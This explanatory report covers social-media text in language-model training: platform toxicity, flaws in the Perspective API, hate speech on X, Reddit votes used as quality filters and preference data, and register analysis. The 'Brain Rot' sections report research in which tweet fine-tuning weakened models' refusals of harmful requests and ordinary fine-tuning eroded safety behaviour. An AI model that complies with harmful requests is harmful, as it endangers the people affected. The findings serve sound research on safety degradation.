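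Gab and Voat, which had the fewest restrictions on content, are the most toxic. Usenet was also hard to moderate, yet its rates resemble Reddit's. Gab and Voat advertised free speech and probably attracted people banned from other sites, so the lack of moderation may not be the whole explanation. Anonymity doesn't explain much of the pattern. Facebook asks people to use their real names, but its 6% rate for news is only slightly below those of Twitter and YouTube, where many people use pseudonyms.

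Longer threads had a higher proportion of toxic comments on every platform and topic except Usenet's politics group. Within long threads, that proportion stayed roughly level from beginning to end, so threads don't seem to get more toxic as they go on. A more likely explanation is that divisive subjects produce both more comments and ruder ones. Where Avalle and colleagues could estimate users' politics from the news outlets they engaged with, longer threads had a wider mix of left- and right-leaning commenters.

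Choosing long threads for a dialogue corpus, because they contain more turns to learn from, would also raise the proportion of insults. Extremely toxic users were rare, and most active users had written at least one toxic comment, so removing a few bad accounts wouldn't solve the problem.

Most of the topics were contentious, so the rates probably overstate the toxicity of each platform as a whole. Aleksandric and colleagues found a lower rate, 2.4%, in random tweets, which supports this, although they used a stricter cut-off of 0.7. The other big limitation is that the Twitter data stop in January 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought the company, so they provide almost no information about X.

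### What the toxicity scores measure

Both studies used the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained the model behind the service on comments that paid or volunteer raters had judged for toxicity, taken from sources such as Wikipedia and The New York Times.

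Avalle and colleagues interpret a Perspective score of 0.6 as meaning that six in ten readers would find the comment toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and rejects that interpretation. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set in which half of the comments were toxic, a proportion not found in any real forum.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the scores are exactly right for the half-toxic set. A comment that scores 0.6 is then 1.5 times as likely to be toxic as not. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become

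1.5 × (5 / 95) ≈ 0.08

which is a probability of about 7%. On the same forum a comment would need a score of 0.95 to have an even chance of being toxic. The real scores don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a cut-off of 0.6 can catch many harmless comments. The rates in the table are therefore better for comparing platforms than as counts of rude comments.

Even comparisons go wrong if the errors differ between groups of writers, because a platform with more speakers of a dialect that is scored too harshly would look ruder than it is. Hartmann and colleagues describe several such errors. Early versions of the service gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they named an identity. The service also tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and reclaimed slurs. It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other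 languages, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97.

The service also scores each text without the remark before it, so it can't tell a joke between friends from an insult to a stranger. It often misses hatred that uses no offensive words. It reads only the first 501 characters, and Dolma's Reddit comments are all at least 500 characters long, so it would ignore the end of nearly every one.

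Avalle and colleagues still found a link between thread length and toxicity when they repeated their main analyses with a cut-off of 0.5 and with two other classifiers. This is reassuring, but one of those classifiers, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and probably shares some of Perspective's mistakes.

Developers have used Perspective's toxicity scores to clean training text. Deleting everything above a cut-off removes too much writing by gay people and speakers of African-American English, and leaves veiled hatred in. Testing the finished model with Perspective can't reveal the problem, because Perspective makes the same errors again. Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective without publishing a list of versions, which makes older results hard to check. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, the number classed as toxic fell by 49%.

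Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for its Perspective API and offers no help with moving to a replacement. After that, researchers won't be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later researchers can at least compare a new classifier with Perspective.

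### Hate speech on X since 2022

Hickey and colleagues searched X for English posts from January 2022 to June 2023 that contained words from a list of slurs, and kept those that Perspective scored at 0.7 or higher. In random samples of 100 posts, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after it. To find out whether people were just posting more, the researchers also collected posts that contained the common words "thing", "any" or "tell".

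After Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, the estimated number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 to 3,246 a week, or about 50%, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled. Part of the increase came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer, but the rise is still 44% without the worst week. The increase also began shortly before the purchase, so Musk's policies can't be the only cause.

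These posts remained rare even after the 50% rise, with about one for every 5,700 posts in the ordinary sample, which itself covered only posts with three common words. Training data from X would contain far more ordinary rudeness than slurs.

X disputes this account. It argues that hateful posts should be measured by how often people see them rather than by how many exist, and since the takeover its policy has been to show such posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes X's evidence. In November 2022 Musk published a graph in which views of hate speech had fallen by a third. An outside firm, Sprinklr, used X's list of slurs and found that toxic posts in early 2023 got a third as many views as other posts. X later said that posts it had labelled as hateful reached 81% fewer people.

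Stray thinks both sides may be right, since they measured different things. X hasn't published enough data for anyone to check its figures, and outsiders would have to pay at least $42,000 a month for suitable access. The available figures on likes don't fit well with X's claims. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more of these posts, but the average number of likes per post also rose by 13%, from 2.4 to 2.7. That average should have fallen if X had become much better at hiding hateful posts.

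For training data, the number of posts matters more than the number of views. A hateful post that X shows to nobody still adds its words to a corpus, unless the developer removes it or selects posts by popularity. X's policy of hiding hateful posts instead of deleting them leaves more of this text for a model to learn from, even if the policy works as the company says. According to Stray, X suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024.

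More recent counts come mainly from campaign groups. In *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic* (Ben-David, 2026), the Combat Antisemitism Movement reports on 12 hours of posts containing the word "Jew". The choice of word probably raised the share of antisemitic posts, since hostile writers may prefer it to "Jewish". *Anti-South Asian hate rises across US online platforms* (Mullick, 2026) describes a count of more than 500,000 hateful posts about South Asians. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested X's moderation in *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) and found that X enforced its own rules inconsistently.

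According to a campaign group cited in Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, violent threats and wishes of harm in replies to ten candidates on X rose fivefold before the November 2026 midterm elections. Candidates in close races attract more abuse as an election approaches, so part of that rise would probably have happened on any platform. These counts show that X has plenty of hateful text today, but they all cover only posts about a particular group or replies to particular people. They can't replace Hickey and colleagues' comparison with ordinary posts, which ended in June 2023 after X had cut back researchers' access to its data.

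## Votes and popularity as filters on training text

Users of social platforms rate each other's posts, and developers have used these ratings to decide what counts as good text. Developers have used Reddit votes to select web pages for training, to choose examples of good writing for automatic filters, and to obtain comparisons between better and worse answers. A platform's users can therefore influence a model even if its training data contains few or none of their posts.

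### Pages that Reddit users linked to

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) named this collection WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted pages that people had screened, but paying people to screen the whole web would have cost too much, so they took links from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). This produced 45 million links. After OpenAI removed duplicates and cleaned up the text, 8 million pages remained, containing 40 gigabytes of text, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model.

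Three karma is a low bar, because a new Reddit post starts with one point from its own author, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes from everyone else. The researchers took the karma as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny", according to a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*. A funny page can reach three karma without being accurate or well written.

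WebText left out the Reddit discussions. If someone posted a newspaper article under an angry title and 400 people argued about it, only the article went into WebText. GPT-2 therefore learned mostly from journalists, bloggers and other people who write web pages. Reddit's young and largely male users influenced which subjects and publications it learned from, but WebText did not include the way they wrote or treated each other.

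For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI collected more of these linked pages and made them one of five sources. The model's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gives this larger version, WebText2, 22% of the training mix. Another 60% came from Common Crawl, and Reddit votes affected that part too. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, and then used it to score each Common Crawl page from 0 to 1. A page with score s had this chance of staying in:

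chance of keeping the page = (2 − s)^(−9)

A page that scored 1 always stayed. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance. The classifier thus applied the preferences of Reddit's voters, mixed with those of Wikipedia's editors and book publishers, to pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt such a filter and used it to score articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Because the filter's examples of good text came from three kinds of source, the result doesn't show how much of this pattern came from Reddit.

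### Was Reddit a third of the training set?

In his June 2026 interview, Reddit's Steve Huffman said OpenAI's "last public research paper" had put Reddit at "about a third of their training set". PPC Land reports that he dated the paper to the time of GPT-2 or GPT-3 and acknowledged that AI companies don't tell him how much Reddit text they use now.

Neither paper supports a figure of one third:

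| Share of the training mix | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's own posts and comments | none | not a listed source |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 100% | 22% |
| Text that Reddit votes helped to select | 100% | 82% |

The 82% figure combines WebText2 with the filtered Common Crawl pages. WebText2's 22% share of GPT-3's training mix is closest to Huffman's figure, but its pages are mostly from other sites. WebText2 made up only about 4% of the text OpenAI had collected. Its share of the training mix was larger because OpenAI trained on it roughly three times and used less than half of the Common Crawl text. Common Crawl probably contains some Reddit threads too, but the GPT-3 paper doesn't report how many survived the filter.

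Ben Smith, who interviewed Huffman, concluded that "the language of LLMs is largely the language of Reddit". GPT-2 and GPT-3 are poor evidence for this, because a news story that a Reddit user links to is still in the reporter's language. Newer models could have been trained on much more Reddit conversation, particularly those from the companies that have licensed it, but OpenAI's early papers can't show whether they were.

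### Answers from r/explainlikeimfive

Newer filters take their examples of good text from Reddit's comments. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, compared ways of choosing training text from the web. For one filter, half the examples of good text were high-scoring answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of things such as inflation or magnetism and other users vote on the answers. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers.

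They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them these good examples and half a random sample of web pages that had passed basic spam filters. The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast program that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists across a page and calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the average. Because the two halves are equally large, the score of a page x is roughly

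score(x) = G(x) / (G(x) + W(x))

where G(x) is how common this kind of wording is in the good examples and W(x) is how common it is in the web sample. Wording that is four times as common in the good examples scores 0.8, and wording that is four times as common on the web scores 0.2. The researchers ranked all pages by score, kept the top 10% and dropped the rest.

A page can therefore score well without being true or clear, as long as it looks more like a popular answer than like the rest of the web. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, with little prose like that in books or encyclopedias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that many of the pages given a 0% chance of being good by a classifier built in the same way were well-formed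 and informative. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are common on the web and rare among the good examples. The formula predicts this mistake. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also found that such classifiers give extra weight to the good examples that least resemble ordinary web pages.

DCLM's recipe still worked better than the older ones. Its researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on the pages that different classifiers selected, then averaged each model's results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

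| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| r/explainlikeimfive and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3's approach) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

In this comparison, pages Reddit users linked to were the worst examples, and answers they upvoted were part of the best set. The comparison can't show how much the upvoted answers contributed, because they were always mixed with OpenHermes. Many of the tasks also consist of answering questions, which favours a filter that selects questions and answers. The researchers didn't measure how the resulting models converse.

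Other developers adopted the recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) used DCLM's classifier alongside one of its own, and *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and laptops, lists r/explainlikeimfive among the examples for its filter. *Olmo 3* added WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, which contains machine-generated dialogues, to the set of good examples. Of its four sets, only the Reddit answers consist of people answering other people's questions.

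Olmo 3's developers also changed how the score affects the training mix. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. In one example from *Olmo 3*, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. If the total amount of text stays the same, that top 5% then supplies 35% of the topic's tokens.

This procedure applies to the web pages that make up three-quarters of the main pretraining mix, so votes on one subreddit had some influence on most of what Olmo 3 trained on, even though the mix has no separate Reddit source. Ranking pages within each topic keeps the filter from removing a whole subject such as politics, but the filter can still favor an explainer over a news report on the same events.

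The influence of r/explainlikeimfive may be declining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares DCLM's classifier with a newer one trained on quality judgements. The newer classifier was 1.35 times as efficient, meaning a model trained on the text it selected needed about a quarter less compute to predict general web text equally well.

### Upvotes as preferences

Post-training often requires many judgements about which of two answers is better. Paying people to make them is expensive, but Reddit's users have already voted on millions of answers for free. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset released in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the one with more points counts as the preferred answer.

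Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the preferred comment was posted later. If a comment from noon has 10 points and one from three o'clock has 40, the dataset includes the pair because the later comment scored higher in less time. If the noon comment has the 40 points, the dataset excludes the pair because that comment's lead might be due to timing.

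Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number r for how good it is. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 higher than r(B), the formula gives an 88% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the pairs, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers with a high r. Meta included Stanford Human Preferences in the data for Llama 2's reward models. Whatever wins votes on Reddit, whether accuracy, wit or a popular opinion, can raise r and influence the assistant.

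Votes partly depend on earlier votes. In an experiment reported in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave a single upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than comments left alone. Because the choice was random, quality can't explain the difference. Keeping only pairs of comments in which the higher-scored one was posted later removes the advantage of an early start, but not the effect of a single chance upvote.

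Users also vote for what they agree with. Reddit asks them in its etiquette guide not to downvote a comment just because they disagree with it, which suggests that some do. Some votes are fraudulent. Reddit cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, PPC Land reports, and some accounts collect karma with ordinary posts before they turn to spam. Developers can't correct for who voted because Reddit doesn't reveal voters' identities.

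A subreddit's rules affect what a comparison between two replies means. A pair from r/ChangeMyView, which is also in the dataset, usually shows which of two challenges to the poster was more popular, so it can't show whether people would have preferred agreement. On a subreddit that doesn't ask for disagreement, a reply that takes the poster's side might win because it is pleasant to read.

### Popular tweets as training text

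On X, likes and reposts are the closest equivalent of Reddit's votes. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether posts with a lot of engagement are worse training text than posts with none. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people.

The experiment used continued pretraining on four models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 3 4B. One copy of each model trained on tweets of at most 30 tokens with a popularity count above 500. Another trained on tweets of more than 100 tokens with no engagement. Both sets contained 1.22 million tokens, and each copy trained on its set three times.

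Continued pretraining makes a model worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained every copy on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and machine-written answers. As a baseline, they gave the same training to a copy that had seen no tweets.

The reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and the models were asked to think step by step. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and a higher risk score means a model complied more. TRAIT measures which actions a model picks in described situations, where some of the options fit traits such as psychopathy. These choices can't establish that the model has a personality.

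| Model | Test | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| | AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| | Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| | AdvBench risk | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| | Psychopathy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | ARC-Challenge | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 |
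| | AdvBench risk | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
| | Psychopathy | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| | AdvBench risk | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 |
| | Psychopathy | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored 4 to 15 points lower on reasoning after training on the popular short tweets than on the long, unpopular ones. The jump in psychopathy was largely confined to Llama, whose score was erratic. It was 29.4 when half of the training text was popular short tweets and 39.7 when none was. Agreeableness, another TRAIT score, was lower after the popular tweets in all four models, by 11 points in Llama and 2 to 3 points in the others. A platform's popular posts may therefore make a model somewhat less agreeable, but only Llama showed a large effect.

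### What the comparison groups show

Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but about half of that rise also appeared in the control group, which was trained on tweets that nobody had engaged with.

Llama's reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 72.1 after training on the control tweets. Instruction tuning alone can't explain the drop, because the baseline copy received the same tuning. Unless the drop was chance variation between runs, the extra round of training must have contributed. But other text might have had the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that tweets are especially bad.

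The baseline is also a Llama model that was instruction-tuned again, on Alpaca, after Meta released it. That tuning may account for some of the baseline's AdvBench risk of 61.4, since earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

Xing and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help to separate these effects. They trained Llama on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, and on tweets chosen at random:

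| Llama 3 8B after training on | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages harmed reasoning and refusals more than training on long, unpopular tweets did, so much of the gap between the baseline and the control group is probably a general effect of further training. Popular short tweets were still clearly worse than web pages, by 9 points on reasoning and 19 on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

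Random tweets best show what a developer would get by adding X posts without selecting them. They were no worse than web pages for reasoning, but worse for long texts and refusals. Shortness is a more likely cause of the worse results than popularity, since about half of the tweets were 30 tokens or shorter. Popularity can hardly be the cause, because fewer than 3% of the tweets in the researchers' collection passed the popularity threshold.

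The main experiment changed popularity and length together, so the researchers also tested each one separately:

| Difference between the copies trained on junk and control tweets | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instead of long | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular instead of ignored | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short and popular instead of long and ignored | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

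Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning, but less for the other two. It is unclear why popularity matters. The popular short tweets were angrier and more negative than the long ignored ones, but their vocabulary was about as varied and they contained fewer duplicates. A popular tweet may also come from a famous account whose followers would like almost anything it posted.

Xing and colleagues used popularity differently from DCLM, so their results don't necessarily contradict DCLM's success with upvoted answers. DCLM's voters compared answers to the same question, and its classifier used the winning answers only to find other pages. Xing and colleagues trained models directly on viral posts about any topic. A post can get many likes for explaining something well on one site and for being a good insult on another, so a popularity filter that works for Reddit may not improve text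 from X.

### Judging tweets by their content

Xing and colleagues tried a second definition of junk, based on a tweet's content instead of its likes. They had a GPT model label conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about a perfect life as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets as high quality. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the model's labels.

This distinction had a weaker effect. Llama scored 67.7 on ARC-Challenge with reasoning after training on junk tweets, compared with 76.6 after training on high-quality ones. Replacing only a fifth of the junk with high-quality tweets eliminated the difference. The AdvBench risk was nearly the same after junk (84.4) as after high-quality tweets (83.8), and both scores were far above the baseline's 61.4. Agreeableness was 82.0 after the junk, compared with 70.6 after the high-quality tweets.

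A developer who used a language model to remove bad tweets might therefore protect the trained model's reasoning but not its refusals. The filter would also miss much of the engagement effect, because a popular short joke can be harmless by every criterion on the list.

### Lost ability or a new habit

Many of Llama's mistakes after training on popular short tweets seem to reflect a change in how it answers questions. It got 501 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong and gave no reasoning in about 75% of those answers, although the prompt had asked for it. After training on tweets selected only for being short, it got 402 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of those answers.

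When the researchers didn't ask for reasoning, the gap between the two main groups of tweets was much smaller, with scores of 46.2 and 41.6, so much of the 15-point gap comes from losing the benefit of step-by-step work. A model trained on one-line posts may have learned to reply with one line, which is a change in style rather than ability. But the 4.6-point gap that remains without reasoning suggests that the tweets also somewhat reduced what the model could answer.

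The researchers tried several ways to repair the Llama model. When it criticised and rewrote its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. Criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, worked better, and after six rounds Llama skipped reasoning about as rarely as the baseline. This shows that Llama could still follow a line of reasoning with help, though some of the improvement came from GPT-4o mini's knowledge.

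More instruction tuning helped only partly. The researchers increased the Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. In the best repaired models, the gap with the baseline narrowed from 20.0 to 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, from 22.9 to 9 on RULER, and from 27.4 to 17.4 on AdvBench. The models recovered much of their ability with long texts but little of their reasoning. Further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages helped less than instruction tuning.

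Alpaca is a weak remedy by current standards. Its answers come from an older OpenAI model, and most are short and contain no careful reasoning. Current post-training uses far more examples, and often reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, so the experiment can't show that the damage would persist after it.

### How far the results reach

The first objection is that the tweets could have had almost no effect if they had been scattered through pretraining, a situation Xing and colleagues say they didn't try to simulate. Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, about four million times as much text as it then read in three passes through the tweets. Such large effects from so little text suggest that the last text a model trains on has a strong influence. The effects also depended on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). With a rate ten times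 smaller, the popular short tweets lowered the RULER score by 4 points relative to the control tweets, instead of 19.

Larger models may be less affected, but there is little evidence for this. Llama 3 70B's score on ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on popular short tweets. The researchers report no result for that model with control tweets, so the drop could be a general effect of further training.

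*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, as submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes experiments designed "to causally isolate data quality". The abstract of the October 2026 revision drops that phrase, though it still suggests that the social effects of data could cause a decline. The weaker claim is sensible, because the two groups of tweets differ in length, mood and repetition as well as popularity.

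The study covers only X, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Xing and colleagues warn against applying the results to Reddit, where threads are longer and communities have their own topics. Repeating the experiment with upvoted and ignored comments of equal length from the same subreddits would show whether Reddit's votes carry a similar risk.

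## How a platform's writing style carries over

When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on short, popular tweets, it began to answer science questions in one line, without the reasoning they had asked for. Most changes in style are harder to see, partly because readers notice a text's subject before its grammar. Linguists therefore measure register by counting grammatical features that occur in writing on any subject.

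### How linguists measure register

The standard method comes from the linguist Douglas Biber. In 1988 Biber counted 67 features in collections of British speech and writing. The features included pronouns, contractions, questions, passives and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction" and "kindness"). Biber then reduced them to a few dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which measurements rise and fall together.

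The strongest dimension runs from involved to informational language. Involved texts have many first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, present-tense verbs and verbs for thoughts and feelings. Informational texts have many nouns, prepositions, adjectives and long words. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) gives average scores of about 35 for face-to-face conversation, 20 for personal letters, 0 for general fiction and −15 for academic prose. Nearly every later study of this kind has found a similar dimension, even in languages as different as Korean and Somali. The 1988 collections contain no online posts, but a pattern this stable probably holds for such posts too.

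To score a text, researchers convert each feature's rate into a z-score, which is its distance from the average in a reference collection, measured in standard deviations:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

They add the z-scores of the involved features and subtract those of the informational ones, a calculation that the online tutorial *Multi-Dimensional Analysis* works through. Take three invented texts about buses:

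- a tweet: "honestly you can't fix this city lol I'm so done"
- a Reddit comment: "I took the bus to work for a year. It's slow, but you save enough money for a decent holiday."
- an encyclopedia sentence: "The introduction of bus lanes in the city was followed by a reduction in average journey times of six minutes."

The table gives each feature's rate per 100 words, with the z-score in brackets. The averages and standard deviations are also invented.

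| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Tweet | Reddit comment | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First- and second-person pronouns | 5 (5) | 20 (+3) | 10 (+1) | 0 (−1) |
| Contractions | 2 (2) | 20 (+9) | 5 (+1.5) | 0 (−1) |
| Nouns, except nominalisations | 20 (5) | 10 (−2) | 25 (+1) | 30 (+2) |
| Prepositions | 10 (5) | 0 (−2) | 15 (+1) | 25 (+3) |
| **Score** | | **16** | **0.5** | **−7** |

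The tweet's score is 3 + 9 + 2 + 2 = 16, because subtracting a negative z-score adds to the total. With "cannot" instead of "can't", the score would be 11. A single tweet is too short to score reliably, so researchers need many of them.

The encyclopedia sentence also contains two nominalisations, "introduction" and "reduction", and a passive verb, "was followed", but these don't count toward this score. In the 1988 results, which the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* reproduces, nominalisations belong mainly to a dimension for explicit, elaborated reference, and passives to one for abstract and technical style. A writer or a model can therefore use many contractions and many nominalisations at once, though people seldom do.

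### Training on one register at a time

The most direct way to learn what a register contributes is to train a model on it alone. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) did this with small models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used a large collection of English web pages that a classifier had already labelled by register, and pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens from one register, such as discussion forums, song lyrics, or opinion (reviews, opinion blogs and sermons). If a register had less text than that, they repeated it. They then tested every model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

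| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

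Forum text did better than news but 1.6 points worse than opinion. The difference also appeared when the researchers combined registers in equal parts. A mixture of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%. Adding narrative text brought it to 47.2%, and then adding forum discussions brought it to 46.4%.

This is weak evidence that forum text does harm. Each addition left less room for everything else, so the forum posts may have displaced more useful pages, as Myntti and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained only one model on each mixture, so a difference of less than one point could be partly due to chance. Even the mixture with forum posts beat the random sample of the whole web.

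The experiment didn't measure how the models write. A model trained only on forums will almost certainly write like a forum, but it would be more useful to know how a model's style changes when forums supply 3%, 10% or 30% of the text, and the benchmarks don't measure that. The Dolma team's test of ways to format threads didn't measure style either. The results do give developers who choose training text by exam-style scores a reason to cut discussion and keep opinion. The balance between conversation and monologue in a model's training data may therefore be a side effect of developers trying to improve its science answers.

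### What post-training does to style

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so they encounter a platform's style only if it remains after post-training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested how closely both kinds of model match human style. They took 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic papers, blogs, film and television scripts, and transcribed speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, had it write the next 500 words, and compared the result with the second passage. They told the assistants to keep the same style and tone, while the base models just continued the text.

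GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "the mayor smiled, waving at the crowd", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often, but it used passives without a named actor only about half as often. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused participial clauses and nominalisations, but the base versions were much closer to human rates.

The Llama comparison matters most because it separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The base models show the assistants' style less strongly than the assistants do, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute it mainly to instruction tuning. They can't say which part of the tuning is responsible, because the companies don't publish the details. Raters may have preferred dense, polished answers, or the example tasks may have included a lot of summarising.

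Model size made little difference to grammar. When a classifier was used to identify the source of a passage from its grammar, most of its mistakes confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. A simpler classifier distinguished human text from base-model text with only about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but its accuracy was typically above 90% for text from the assistants.

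The assistants' word choice also differed from people's. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and it used "tapestry" in 23% of its passages, regardless of genre. The assistants used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Swearing is therefore among the platform habits that post-training suppresses most.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models now, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) still finds a similar shift. It reports that essays people wrote with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays they wrote alone. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas human revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

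Recent Reddit archives are probably less conversational because some users have a chatbot tidy up their comments. This editing tends to leave fewer pronouns and more nouns, which makes a text less involved on Biber's scale.

### Is it the language of Reddit?

Given these findings, Ben Smith's remark that "the language of LLMs is largely the language of Reddit" is mostly wrong as a description of how assistants write. According to PPC Land, Smith made it after Steve Huffman had argued that Reddit is valuable to AI companies because its threads capture natural speech and not the register of a book or an encyclopedia. If assistants had picked up that natural speech, their writing should be full of "I", "you" and plain verbs, but by default their style is closer to the opposite.

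Base models might still default to Reddit's style, but Reinhart and colleagues didn't design their study to test this. Their collection has no Reddit threads, and every prompt included 500 words of a particular genre. A base model that continues a news report in the same style is following the prompt, which is little evidence of the style it would use without one. A better test would let base models write unprompted and check whether the results are closer to Reddit than to other sources.

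Smith may also have meant vocabulary or subject matter more than grammar. A model can learn from Reddit which vacuum cleaners people recommend, yet write its own recommendations in the style of a brochure.

### When the platform's style returns

Post-training changes how a model writes by default, but it may leave other styles available. A prompt that looks like a post could then bring back the platform's style.

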